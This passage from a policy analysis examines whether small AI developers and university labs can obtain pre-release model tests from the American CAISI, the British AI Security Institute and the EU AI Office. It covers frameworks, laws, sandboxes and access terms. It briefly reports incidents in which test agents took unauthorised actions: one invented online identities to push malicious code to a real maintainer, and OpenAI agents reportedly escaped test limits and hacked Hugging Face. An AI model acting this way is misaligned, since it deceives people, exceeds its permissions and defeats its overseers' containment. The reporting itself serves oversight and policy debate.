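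Legion is a customer of AI developers and doesn't train its own models, so its experience is not direct evidence about small developers seeking tests. But the argument about planning also applies to small developers. A startup might keep its model closed for an extra month if it knew this would get it a government test, but it can't make that choice sensibly without knowing the rules.

In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules.

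Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the text of the framework. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
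- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority
- 28 records, mostly emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

The emails and one letter are dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government was approving partners both before and after it finished the framework. It said it kept the partners secret because it had drawn their names from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national security purposes.

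The reasons for withholding the framework itself are harder to assess. The government relied partly on the exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. That seems to conflict with the official's suggestion in August that the framework was unclassified. Some details could be sensitive, since a published threshold might help a developer train a model to score just below it. But officials could probably publish who may apply, whom to contact and how long a decision takes without revealing anything about the benchmark.

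Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed. Even if a court rules for Protect Democracy, the framework might be released only in redacted form. The list of records shows that the full framework is seven pages long, so it may not contain much detail about unusual cases such as university labs. Publishing it might not settle whether a university lab could apply.

### How far a university lab would get

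A hypothetical American university lab has adapted an open-weight model to find and repair software flaws. Its own tests suggest that the new version finds flaws the original missed. The lab plans to publish the weights with a research paper in eight weeks, and it wants someone with experience of real cyberattacks to check the model first.

The lab starts by writing to CAISI. The request is reasonable because the model has a clear connection to national security and the lab has evidence to show. If CAISI matched the British institute's 2024 targets, automated tests and some manual work would take up to four weeks, so testing could fit the schedule if it started soon.

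The lab would probably get stuck before testing began. It cannot know whether its model fits CAISI's priorities or when it will get an answer. If CAISI is interested, the university and the government still have to agree on terms for access and confidentiality. Each week of waiting leaves less time for the test, and eventually the researchers must decide whether to delay the paper for a test that may never happen.

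The lab could also try the process under Executive Order 14409. The order names the departments responsible for designing the process but gives developers no contact address. Even if the lab reached the right official, its plan to publish the weights would rule it out under the definition reported in August, so the model would not reach the classified benchmark.

If the lab instead kept the weights private and offered the model only through a website, it would meet the condition that the model be closed, and officials might agree to run the benchmark. But the lab started from an open model, and in mid-2026 the best open models were several months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Unless the lab's changes had made an exceptional difference, the NSA director would probably decide that the model was not state-of-the-art. The 30-day access period would then not begin, and the lab might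 learn little about its score.

If the administration adds frontier-level open models, the lab could still publish the weights as planned, but its model would have to reach that level. For a lab with a biology model, CAISI would be the only realistic choice of the two.

A startup with government contacts would be more likely to get a reply. Reflection AI, for example, could ask its contacts at the Departments of Energy and War for an introduction. The university lab may have no such contacts. If it had no answer after eight weeks, it could hold the model back or publish it based on its own tests. If it published the weights, CAISI could download them the same day without signing anything.

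## Can a small developer get a test in the United Kingdom?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can agree to test a small developer's model, but it chooses which models to test and doesn't appear to have an application process. Its published criteria favour the most advanced systems. They also allow for open-weight models, unlike the framework the White House finished in August, so a startup or university with an unusually risky open model has a stronger case for testing in the UK than in the US. Parliament spent much of 2026 debating whether to make testing compulsory. The government opposes such a law for now, and it might do little for small developers.

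### How AISI chooses models

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the institute in 2023, it wanted the institute to focus on the most advanced AI, whether open or closed. It defined advanced AI to include highly capable general-purpose models and narrow models, built for a specific task, with a high potential for harm. The narrow category is more promising for small developers, because a university lab can't match OpenAI's best general-purpose models but might build a model that designs proteins or finds software flaws unusually well.

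In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose among them using what it called proxies, such as training compute and accessibility, and planned to develop more rigorous estimates of risk. It gave no minimum for training compute, so a developer can't look up whether its model is large enough.

AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, which makes it harder for a small lab to argue that its model deserves attention. The lab can run the evaluations AISI has published, but it can't show how the model would score on the unpublished ones.

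The 2024 statement still seems to be the fullest public account of how AISI selects models. More recent descriptions are shorter and mention only prominent developers. AISI now says it tests "leading AI systems" and collaborates with "top AI companies". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question in October 2025, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". These descriptions don't rule out a small developer, but they suggest that AISI looks for models mainly among the big companies.

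### Asking for a test

AISI's website has no obvious place to submit a model. On November 30, 2026, when the institute posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the site's menu listed research, grants, blog and careers pages and a contact link. A developer would have to use that link or approach someone it already knew there.

Being British doesn't seem to help a developer get a test. AISI's published criteria give no preference to domestic developers, which makes sense for a body that tries to spot dangerous abilities wherever they appear. Ministers do want to support smaller British companies for economic reasons. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that he and the technology secretary had shifted their focus to "small tech rather than big tech" (transcript: Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the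 future of the workforce*, 2026). He said the government preferred fields where Britain was already strong, such as computer vision, drug discovery and new materials, to spending heavily on a frontier language model.

If that policy works, many British developers will build specialised models, which fall within AISI's scope only when the potential for harm is high. A drug-discovery model that could also design toxic molecules might qualify, but a model that reads medical scans probably wouldn't.

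Grants are another way to reach the AI Security Institute, which has more than £15 million for outside researchers. The institute describes this as funding for research into solutions to AI risks, and the description doesn't mention testing a recipient's own model. Individual calls may have different terms, but a lab should assume that a grant pays only for research.

A research project could still lead to a test. EleutherAI worked with AISI on filtering training data, and a lab studying safeguards on its own model would have a reason to share the model with AISI's staff. The founding document also promised partnerships with academics, because companies too often denied them access to advanced AI. A university would probably have a better chance of getting a test by proposing joint research on a model's risks than by asking for a safety check. But joint research would be slower, so it suits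 a lab planning a series of models better than one with a release in two months.

### The case for a legal duty

AISI cannot force anyone to hand over a model. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons whether it was time to review this voluntary approach. She pointed out that AISI's testing before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister who replied mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy" but made no commitment, according to Westminster Brief. In June a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would require high-risk AI to be tested before release (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

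Narayan gave a fuller answer at the July hearing, where the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked him whether it was satisfactory to depend on the goodwill of the Americans. Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had early access to models because of a law. He said Britain was the only other country that could test the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and argued that the companies cooperated because AISI was good at the work. He did not rule out a law, but said any change to the system should be judged by whether it improved on that result.

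Maynard doubted that the access was good enough. He said AISI could not verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was shortened. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail, but he also called Britain's access "very tenuous".

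Later that month, AISI's own tests gave supporters of a law another argument. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs of a hacking evaluation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

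These incidents also show how hard it would be to write a legal testing requirement. eWeek noted that a law would have to specify whether a test covers only the model or also the tools, passwords and internet access that turn it into an agent. A company that hosts its own model controls much of that setup, but a developer who publishes weights does not, because each user can connect the model to different tools.

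### Who would have to be tested?

Several people and organisations have proposed stronger powers, mostly with large companies in mind:

- In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).
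- In November a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in British AI policy. They included the lack of legal powers over model access and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
- On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release, as Constantin reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026).

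Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessments are for aircraft and medicines. Her proposal also covers open-weight models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

There is no agreed threshold for which developers would have to take part in testing. In September, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask the largest companies whether developers should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The question suggests a threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of the company's size. Two months later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first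 among ten gaps.

If the threshold limited the law to the most capable models, nearly all small developers would be unaffected. A law covering every open-weight release would apply even to university labs and volunteers who upload altered models from home. AISI could not test all of those releases, so the law would have to exempt weaker models or let private firms do the testing, probably at the developer's expense.

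If Parliament required tests of the leading models, that would not in itself give smaller developers a right to a test. AISI would have to do the required tests first, so a startup below the threshold could find it even harder to get one, unless the same law gave AISI more staff or required it to accept requests.

### The government's position

For most of the year, ministers have not committed to a particular approach. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

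On October 12, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures the government announced that day focused on defending public services against cyberattacks and reporting serious AI incidents. They did not include a duty to test models.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in principle on November 30. He told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing risks, possibly while working inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). That arrangement might work for OpenAI, but a five-person startup or a volunteer has no workplace to host the experts. Burnham also wanted developers to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download the weights.

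Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter, he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a law passed by Britain alone could cut the country off from technology it needs. The government would rather seek international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

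Reynolds has a point about large foreign companies, which could release their models later in Britain or not at all. His argument is weaker for developers based in Britain, who can't avoid British law so easily. Open models are hard to regulate because people in Britain could still download a Chinese model that had never had a British test, while a lab in Cambridge had to wait for one. A law without a size or capability threshold might be hardest on the developers with the least money and the least dangerous models.

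### When Washington asked to go first

AISI's access to models depends on both the companies and the American government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, 2026, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

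The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to a group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access.

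According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had lifted the restriction, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

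According to Computer Weekly, MPs were already concerned in 2024 about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite companies' promises at Bletchley Park. In July 2026 the Commons science committee responded to American limits on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported.

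The September episode weakens Narayan's argument that AISI's expertise is enough to secure access. The institute was as skilled in September as it had been in July, and it still lost access to a major model. A British law might not have helped much, though. Parliament could ban Anthropic from selling an untested model in Britain, but it couldn't make the White House let the company share one. Anthropic might then have kept the model out of the country, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

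### Would a small foreign developer face the same obstacle?

The White House probably wouldn't intervene with a small American developer. The official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model", and it was meant to protect American systems from abilities that attackers did not yet have. A startup like Arcee AI, whose model is weaker than models that anyone can already download, gives the White House little reason to intervene. Since the reversal, it should be free to send AISI its weights before release.

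The risk would grow if a small American developer built an exceptional model, such as an open one that was better at hacking than any other. The White House could ask to see it first, and a startup with government customers would find it hard to refuse. A delay of a few weeks might leave no time for a British test. Anthropic could give AISI its next model instead, but a university lab might not have another one to offer.

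The nationality argument doesn't apply to developers outside the United States, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Their governments could object to sharing a sensitive model with Britain, though there is no public sign that any has. For most small developers, British or foreign, the harder part would be persuading AISI to spend time on their model.

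## Can a small developer get a test from the EU AI Office?

A small developer can't apply to the EU AI Office for a test of its model before release, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives developers no way to request one. The Office supervises developers under the Act and can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the developer is following the law or to investigate a serious risk.

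Two other parts of the EU system come closer to a testing service for small companies. The Code of Practice lets them ask the Office for help with outside testing, but only if their models are among the most powerful. The regulatory sandboxes give small companies priority, but they test AI products rather than the models inside them.

### Which models face the strictest rules

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Further rounds of training add to the count.

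The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know how much computing a training run will need before they start it, so the Office should hear about such a model well before the public can use it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

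The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An older European Commission Q&A lists a model's measured abilities, number of users and access to tools among the criteria. A startup's popular open model could therefore face the strictest rules after a fairly modest training run. The startup could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Act has no procedure for volunteering for designation, and few developers would want one, because designation brings new duties without guaranteeing a government test.

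Specialised models may fall outside these rules. A model that only designs proteins probably doesn't count as general-purpose, so the Office couldn't use its model-evaluation power on it, even if the model could help someone make a toxin. The British institute's criteria do include narrow models with a high potential for harm.

### A worked example: Apertus

The Swiss open model Apertus shows how close a large academic project can come to the threshold. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules also cover foreign developers who make a model available in the EU, including as a download.

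A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. The 6 is there because the computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

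6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This estimate is 63% of the threshold, so the true figure would have to be almost 60% higher for Apertus to cross it. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, comes to about 7% of the threshold on the same amount of text.

The law therefore doesn't presume that Apertus poses a systemic risk, and most university models are much smaller. But a publicly funded project could reach the threshold. The Swiss team would cross it by training a model with the same number of parameters on about 24 trillion tokens. The universities would then have the same basic testing duties as OpenAI or Google.

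The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger Apertus model, that would be about 2 × 10^24 operations. A volunteer who removes a model's refusals on a home computer uses a tiny fraction of that, so the Office would probably not regard the volunteer as the provider, even though the altered copy may be more dangerous than the original.

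### What developers must do themselves

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks. The article doesn't require a government body to repeat the tests or approve the release.

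Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly about documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of their own evaluations, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

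Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A university that publishes the weights under a research-only licence would probably not qualify. Developers who qualify still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

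The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If a future version of Apertus crossed the threshold, its developers would have to document and evaluate it as any company would, however openly they released it. By contrast, the framework the White House finished in August exempts even the most powerful models if their weights are public.

The exemption reduces paperwork for developers of open models below the threshold, but it also gives the Office less information. These developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that might alert officials to a worrying test result, so a small lab that finds one has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

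### When the Office can evaluate a model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three increasingly strong powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Office can first demand documents and information. If important questions remain, it can evaluate the model itself. Finally, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

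The second power took effect in August 2026, when enforcement began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Office two possible grounds for an evaluation:

- It needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, and the information it has already gathered is not enough.
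- It wants to investigate systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk group, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts.

Neither ground covers a developer that only wants to know whether its model is safe to release. A lab could still write to the Office about an alarming result, and the Office might decide to act on one of them. It would first have to consult the European AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Office to answer and gives the lab no right to a report.

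Asking for the Office's attention could also be risky. The Office could demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or other technical means, including the source code. It could set a deadline and fine the lab for missing it. The Office can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, which might be technically similar to the British institute's, but unlike the institute, the Office may be gathering evidence against the lab.

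The Act is less clear about evaluations before release. Stan reported in August that the Office's power covers them. This makes sense for systemic-risk models, because their developers may have to notify the Commission months before launch. It is doubtful for other models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Office may therefore be unable to formally evaluate a startup's ordinary unreleased model.

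The Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to its model. This might help a small developer, since the officials could point out gaps in its testing, but the Office decides whether to start one. The Commission also runs an AI Act Service Desk, which can help a developer understand the rules but doesn't test models.

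### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out about how a developer should evaluate its model. Independent experts drafted the Code, and developers can sign it to show how they will meet their duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

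Signing a code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This law amended the AI Act from July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law left the threshold and the Office's power to evaluate models unchanged.

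Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

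The first exception could help a startup whose model closely resembles one that has already been fully assessed. The second allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators. The Code suggests looking for them early through a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It may still be able to release the model, so even the strictest part of the EU system doesn't guarantee testing by anyone outside the company.

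Under the Code, smaller companies should also have simpler ways to comply. For outside evaluations, a small signatory may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". This is the closest the Code comes to letting a startup ask the Office for help with a test. But the Office doesn't have to help, and any help could be limited to advice on finding a private evaluator.

Few developers could use this offer, because a company must be small and have a systemic-risk model. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and stays within financial limits. The Code extends the offer to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. Training a model above the threshold costs many millions of euros, so a startup that can afford it may exceed the financial limits. The offer might better suit a small startup whose model is below the threshold but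 which the Commission designates as a systemic-risk model. Most university labs wouldn't qualify because their models aren't in the systemic-risk group.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for independent testing of systemic-risk models before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final Code leaves signatories to find their own evaluators. The draft wording would have given a small developer a much better argument for asking the Office to test its model, but only if it was a systemic-risk model.

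### Do the sandboxes test models?

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, which may include trying the product in real conditions before it goes on sale. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that sandboxes deal with new and complex legal questions from businesses.

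The sandbox terms look attractive to a startup. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires the detailed sandbox rules to ensure that applicants get a decision within three months and that small companies pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs. The Commission's *Article 62* requires member states to give priority to small companies and startups that have a registered office or branch in the EU and meet the entry conditions. Other developers can still apply. Neither the American nor the British institute offers a similar deadline or priority.

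However, the sandboxes are for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. A lab that only wants to publish its model's weights doesn't have a system to enter. If it built a chatbot on the model, it could apply with the chatbot.

Even then, the lab would get a different kind of test, because a sandbox helps a company meet the rules for its product. For example, the authority might check a tool that ranks job applicants for accuracy, security and fairness. The Act doesn't require sandboxes to remove a model's safeguards and test whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A national authority could perhaps agree to include such work in a plan, but it would need specialists and secure facilities that the sandbox rules don't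 guarantee.

Spain's sandbox, for example, opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and is separate from the systemic-risk threshold for models. The Spanish authority then published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its experience with the sandbox.

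The number of sandboxes now running is unclear. In April 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service considered Spain the most advanced country in setting one up. Germany had simulated a sandbox in a pilot project, but that doesn't mean it had one open to applicants. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for member states to get a sandbox running, alone or with other countries, from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027, so some startups may have no national sandbox to apply to until then.

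### Two new routes for AI systems

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up its own sandbox. It would be open to systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and to systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small companies would have priority. A startup that trained a model and built a chatbot on it would fit the eligibility conditions better than a company using someone else's model.

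This sandbox might be a small developer's best chance to work with the Office before a release. The Office's staff would deal with the company that trained the model and could discuss problems in the model itself. But the law allows the Office to create the sandbox without requiring it to, and before the law passed, the Commission was planning to open one in 2028. The sandbox would also accept only AI systems, not models alone, so a university that publishes weights without a product would have nothing to enter.

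Under the Omnibus, a developer can apply for one kind of test, a pre-market check of certain high-risk systems for which the Act requires an outside assessment. The Office is responsible for these checks, but the Commission must assign them to notified bodies, which are organisations authorised to check products against EU rules. The developer pays the notified bodies directly.

An outside assessment under the EU AI Act would help very few small developers of general-purpose models. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as some face-recognition tools, currently need one. The main duties for these systems don't begin until December 2027. The assessors would check whether the product complies with the Act, so a lab wouldn't learn how dangerous its model could become after someone downloaded and changed it.

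### The AI Office's staff and contracts

The Office would need more technical staff to offer tests to developers who asked for them. In 2025 it had more than 125 employees, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the total doesn't show how many could test a model's ability to hack or to help someone make a biological weapon.

The Office plans to buy in some of this expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. One part was for evaluating AI agents. The sum is small beside the British institute's budget, but the contractors could give the Office skills it would struggle to hire directly. The contracts are meant to support the Office's supervision, so a startup shouldn't expect to use them to get its own model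 tested.

The Digital Omnibus requires the Office to have "adequate resources" for enforcing the Act. Its introduction calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the law sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the normal EU budget process. The law also gives the Office more work, including supervising many AI systems built by the companies that made the underlying models. Any new specialists may spend much of their time on this added work.

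It is unclear whether the Office has used its power to evaluate a model since August, because Article 92 doesn't require it to announce evaluations or publish the results. The Commission must adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it chooses outside experts. With a new power and limited staff, the Office has good reason to start with the largest developers, whose models are more likely to pose a systemic risk.

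## What would a test require of a small developer?

A small developer would have to give an institute access to its unreleased model, keep staff available for questions and probably delay the release. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a standard contract. A developer can look up some of the terms but has to guess others from how the institutes have worked with large companies.

### Access to the model

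The best documented requirement is the access AISI wants, which includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, control over its filters, and the ability to fine-tune it. A large company can provide all this through a hosted interface. The company runs the model on its own servers, and testers send prompts over the internet, so it doesn't have to share the weights.

A startup could do the same, but it would have to train a second version of its model and build a fine-tuning service, possibly for a single test. The AI Security Institute also wants protections for its test questions, such as a guarantee that the developer won't log its prompts, because a developer who could read the questions could train the model on them. A startup that rents its hosting would need the same guarantee from the cloud company.

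The hosting arrangement can also limit the test. In July 2026 the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People could already use it online, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. They published their findings on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

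Handing over the weights would be simpler. The testers could then run the model on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 after its release, and fine-tune it themselves. Neither institute appears to have required the weights for testing.

A developer that plans to give the weights away has less to lose from sharing them early than a company like OpenAI does, but a leak could still do harm if the testers had found a problem the developer had not yet fixed. The modified copies are a further risk. AISI has warned that evaluators' work might produce systems that are more dangerous than the originals and therefore need stronger protection. No public rule covers what happens to these copies after a test, so a developer should ask.

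### Confidentiality and intellectual property

AISI has also described how it keeps tests confidential. It divides its staff into groups with named lists, and people see sensitive material only if they need it for their work. It gives each main AI company and each pre-release test a code name. Security specialists regularly attack AISI's systems to look for weaknesses. AISI published this account in 2024, so some details may have changed.

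The American terms are less clear. The June executive order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the White House text doesn't define them. Officials would settle the details later, including how to protect weights and trade secrets, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. The resulting framework is secret, so a startup can't check whether the government may keep a copy of its model or show it to a contractor.

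A CAISI test could involve several agencies. The TRAINS Taskforce, which gives feedback on CAISI's evaluations, includes experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Not all of these agencies would necessarily see a particular model, but a university with partners abroad might have to tell those partners that an American intelligence agency could examine their joint work.

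A developer would presumably keep ownership of its model, because the testers need only permission to use it. Ownership is less clear for a fine-tuned copy or a new attack method that the testers create. AISI wants to share enough for developers to trust its results and act on them, but without revealing its full methods, so a startup could learn that its model had failed a test without seeing the questions.

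### Security conditions in the American framework

Axios, citing people briefed on the framework the White House finished in August, reported that the model would stay in high-security storage during the government's review of up to 30 days. Detailed logs would show who used it, and employees' access to it would be limited. It is unclear whether the storage and logging rules cover the developer's copies, the government's or both. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

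Most small developers won't face these exact conditions, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models. But the conditions are the best available guide to what American officials might ask for, and each would be harder for a university to meet than for a large company.

University labs often train models on computer clusters that many research groups share, and their partners may hold copies elsewhere. Moving the weights to high-security storage would cost money and could stop those partners from working on the model. Access logs are easy to keep for one server, but harder when several institutions have copies. Members of a volunteer group may keep the weights on their home computers, where nobody logs access.

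Limits on employees' access to the model would be hardest on small teams. In a lab of six people, the same researcher may train the model, fix its bugs and write the paper. A doctoral student who lost access for a month might miss a deadline. At a large company, most staff could work on other models in the meantime.

The reported conditions don't mention nationality, but according to NIST, the agreements CAISI announced in May allow testing in classified settings. Foreign researchers probably couldn't take part in that work, which could exclude the person who knows the model best. A university may also have rules against contracts that restrict publication or treat foreign staff differently.

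The request for near-final versions is a problem for research projects that publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Other researchers use them to study how a model's abilities develop. By the time such a project has a near-final version, anyone can already download a checkpoint that may be almost as capable. The project would have to stop publishing checkpoints well before training ends, or accept that the test would come too late to keep much from the public.

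AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one. This might suit these projects better, but in 2024 AISI had not yet worked out how similar the two models would need to be.

### Computing and staff time

Neither institute appears to have said publicly who pays for the computing in a voluntary test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so it presumably paid for that computing. A developer that hosts its model for the testers would probably pay unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

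The computing for automated tests may be fairly cheap. In the hacking tests that UK AISI published in July, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The most a model could use was therefore:

70 × 5 × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens

In a separate test, a longer simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. At GLM-5.2's rate, all the short tasks together would cost about $400, but this is a rough estimate because the price depends on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes. Fine-tuning a large model or reserving chips for the testers could cost far more.

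Staff time is likely to be a bigger burden. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the people most experienced in evaluating the model. They would explain how to get the best performance from it, describe its safeguards and share the results of their own tests. A company like Google has staff for this, but at a small startup the same engineers would probably also be preparing the launch. The institute has not published an estimate of the hours involved.

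### What a 30-day hold could cost

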